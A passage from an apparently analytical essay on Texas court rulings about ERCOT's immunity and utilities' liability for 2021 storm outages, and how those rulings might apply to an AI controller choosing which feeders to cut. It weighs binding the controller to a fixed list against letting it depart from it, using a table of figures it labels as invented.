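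Hecht denied that the ruling left ERCOT unaccountable. According to the opinion, ERCOT answers to the state, and the legislature, which answers to voters, had already overhauled its board. An appeals court judge, Justice Nowell, had earlier rejected this kind of argument, writing that if it were right, ERCOT "could never be liable to anyone other than the PUC", in a passage quoted by Haynes Boone, a law firm that represented Panda. The four dissenting justices stressed that no statute designates ERCOT as part of the government. They urged the legislature to remove some or all of its immunity, according to Community Impact (2023). In March 2026 a federal bankruptcy judge applied the immunity even to a gross negligence claim, brought by the trustee of a failed electricity retailer, Bloomberg Law reported in *Texas Grid Operator Immune From Entrust Gross Negligence Suit* (2026). Political accountability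 did change ERCOT's management after the storm, but it doesn't compensate the families of people who died.

The claims against distribution utilities bear more directly on the choice of feeders. Residents allege that Oncor, CenterPoint and AEP promised to rotate outages and didn't, had no rational plan, and cut power to gas facilities despite a warning a decade earlier. Justice Debra Lehrmann, in *In re Oncor Electric Delivery Co. LLC* (2025), had to assume these allegations were true. The court held that the residents did not, and legally could not, allege that the utilities had "created" or "maintained" a nuisance. The nuisance was the freezing weather, which the utilities failed to relieve but did not cause.

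Gross negligence requires an extreme risk, actual awareness of it, and conscious indifference to other people's safety. The court held that the residents' pleadings didn't show this, but gave them another chance to do so. When ERCOT ordered the first cuts, utilities had to obey "without delay", and nothing in the pleadings suggested that they weren't doing their best. Lehrmann left open whether they had been grossly negligent when planning beforehand or in the hours and days afterwards. To succeed, residents must at least allege that the utilities could have reduced the injuries while still obeying the rules, and chose not to. A utility is presumed not to have been consciously indifferent if it followed guidelines that plausibly required its actions.

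The court did not decide whether utilities owe residents a duty of care in such an emergency, or whether the force majeure clause in the utilities' terms of service protects the companies. A lower court had thrown out the claims of ordinary negligence, so the residents will have to prove more than carelessness. In January 2026 they filed an amended complaint that accuses the utilities of favouring some neighbourhoods. In February the case was back with the trial judge, and the companies' lawyers were planning another appeal.

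### If software had chosen the feeders

None of these rulings mentions AI, so applying them to an AI controller is guesswork. The nuisance ruling would probably stay the same, though, because neither a controller nor an operator causes the cold weather.

Automation could change gross negligence claims more. The court was lenient about the first cuts because people had to make them in a hurry. A controller makes those cuts using weights and limits that people set months earlier, when they had time to think. Automation therefore moves much of the decision from the first cuts, where the utility has its best defence, to the planning stage, which the court left open. Software can't be consciously indifferent in the legal sense, so residents would have to show what the staff knew. If a utility tests its controller in October, finds that one district loses power for 20 hours in every simulated freeze,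 and changes nothing before the same thing happens in January, the test report could be strong evidence that it knew about the risk.

The controller's log could help residents too. They have to allege that the utility could have done better within the rules, and a replay might show a lawful schedule with far fewer long outages. But if the regulator had required the list and the controller had followed it exactly, the utility could claim the presumption that comes with obeying guidelines.

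If ERCOT itself ran the controller that chose which feeders to cut across Texas, people who lost power might have no claim for damages against it, however bad the choice. Under Hecht's opinion, an arm of the state can have some discretion and still be immune. The dissenters would have asked whether the commission actually controlled the conduct in question, which would be hard to show if software picked the feeder by itself. Giving the decision to the grid operator might make outages more consistent, but it would also largely shield the decision from private lawsuits.

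The software supplier's legal position is less certain. The supplier isn't ERCOT, and the court expressly declined to decide whether ERCOT could claim the separate immunity that some government contractors have. A utility's contract could require the supplier to share the cost of errors, but the residents would not be parties to it.

### Letting the controller depart from its list

A fixed list will sometimes require an obviously bad choice. Skibell reported that many dialysis centres closed during the 2021 outages. A controller with this information could have cut the feeder to an empty clinic and left another one on for people at home. It might also detect that the next feeder on the list supplies an unregistered compressor, and that cutting it would stop a 300 MW power station within the hour. Following the list then would harm thousands of people for the sake of consistency. Texas already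 allows human operators to depart from the list.

The first argument for binding the controller to the list is that the controller makes mistakes. Suppose that departing from the list would reduce harm by 10 units in each of 20 out of every 100 emergencies and increase harm in the other 80. The table shows the total effect over 100 emergencies if the controller departs from the list whenever it predicts a benefit.

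| Share of predictions that are right | Good departures | Bad departures | Net harm avoided if a bad one costs 10 | Net harm avoided if a bad one costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 0 | −320 |
| 90% | 18 | 8 | 100 | −60 |
| 95% | 19 | 4 | 150 | 70 |

In this example, a controller that is right 80 percent of the time does no better than the list, because the list is usually right and there are many more chances to depart from it wrongly. If a bad departure can cut off a working clinic, even 90 percent accuracy isn't good enough. These figures are invented, and departures would look much better if the list were poor. But a utility would need evidence of this kind before letting a controller depart from the list, and it won't have much because severe shortages are rare. CSIS warns that faulty or poorly trained models could make reliability problems worse.

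Departures from the list are also hard to judge. If the controller cuts off a clinic to save a power station and the station stays on, nobody can observe what would have happened had the clinic kept its power. The people at the clinic will know only that the utility broke a promise. A hospital that relies on its place in the list may have put off buying a second generator. An attacker who can feed the controller false data could cause it to cut off a protected site. Bressman's concern about arbitrariness is about human agencies, but it applies with more force when an exception rests on a prediction that nobody has checked.

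Even if the controller has to follow the list, the utility can remain free to depart from it. The controller could swap feeders within a tier on its own, since they rank equally, and ask a person before moving one between tiers. For the unregistered compressor, the operator would see one proposal to spare one feeder and cut another, along with the predicted loss of 300 MW. The operator could check this by phoning the power station, without reviewing the whole plan.
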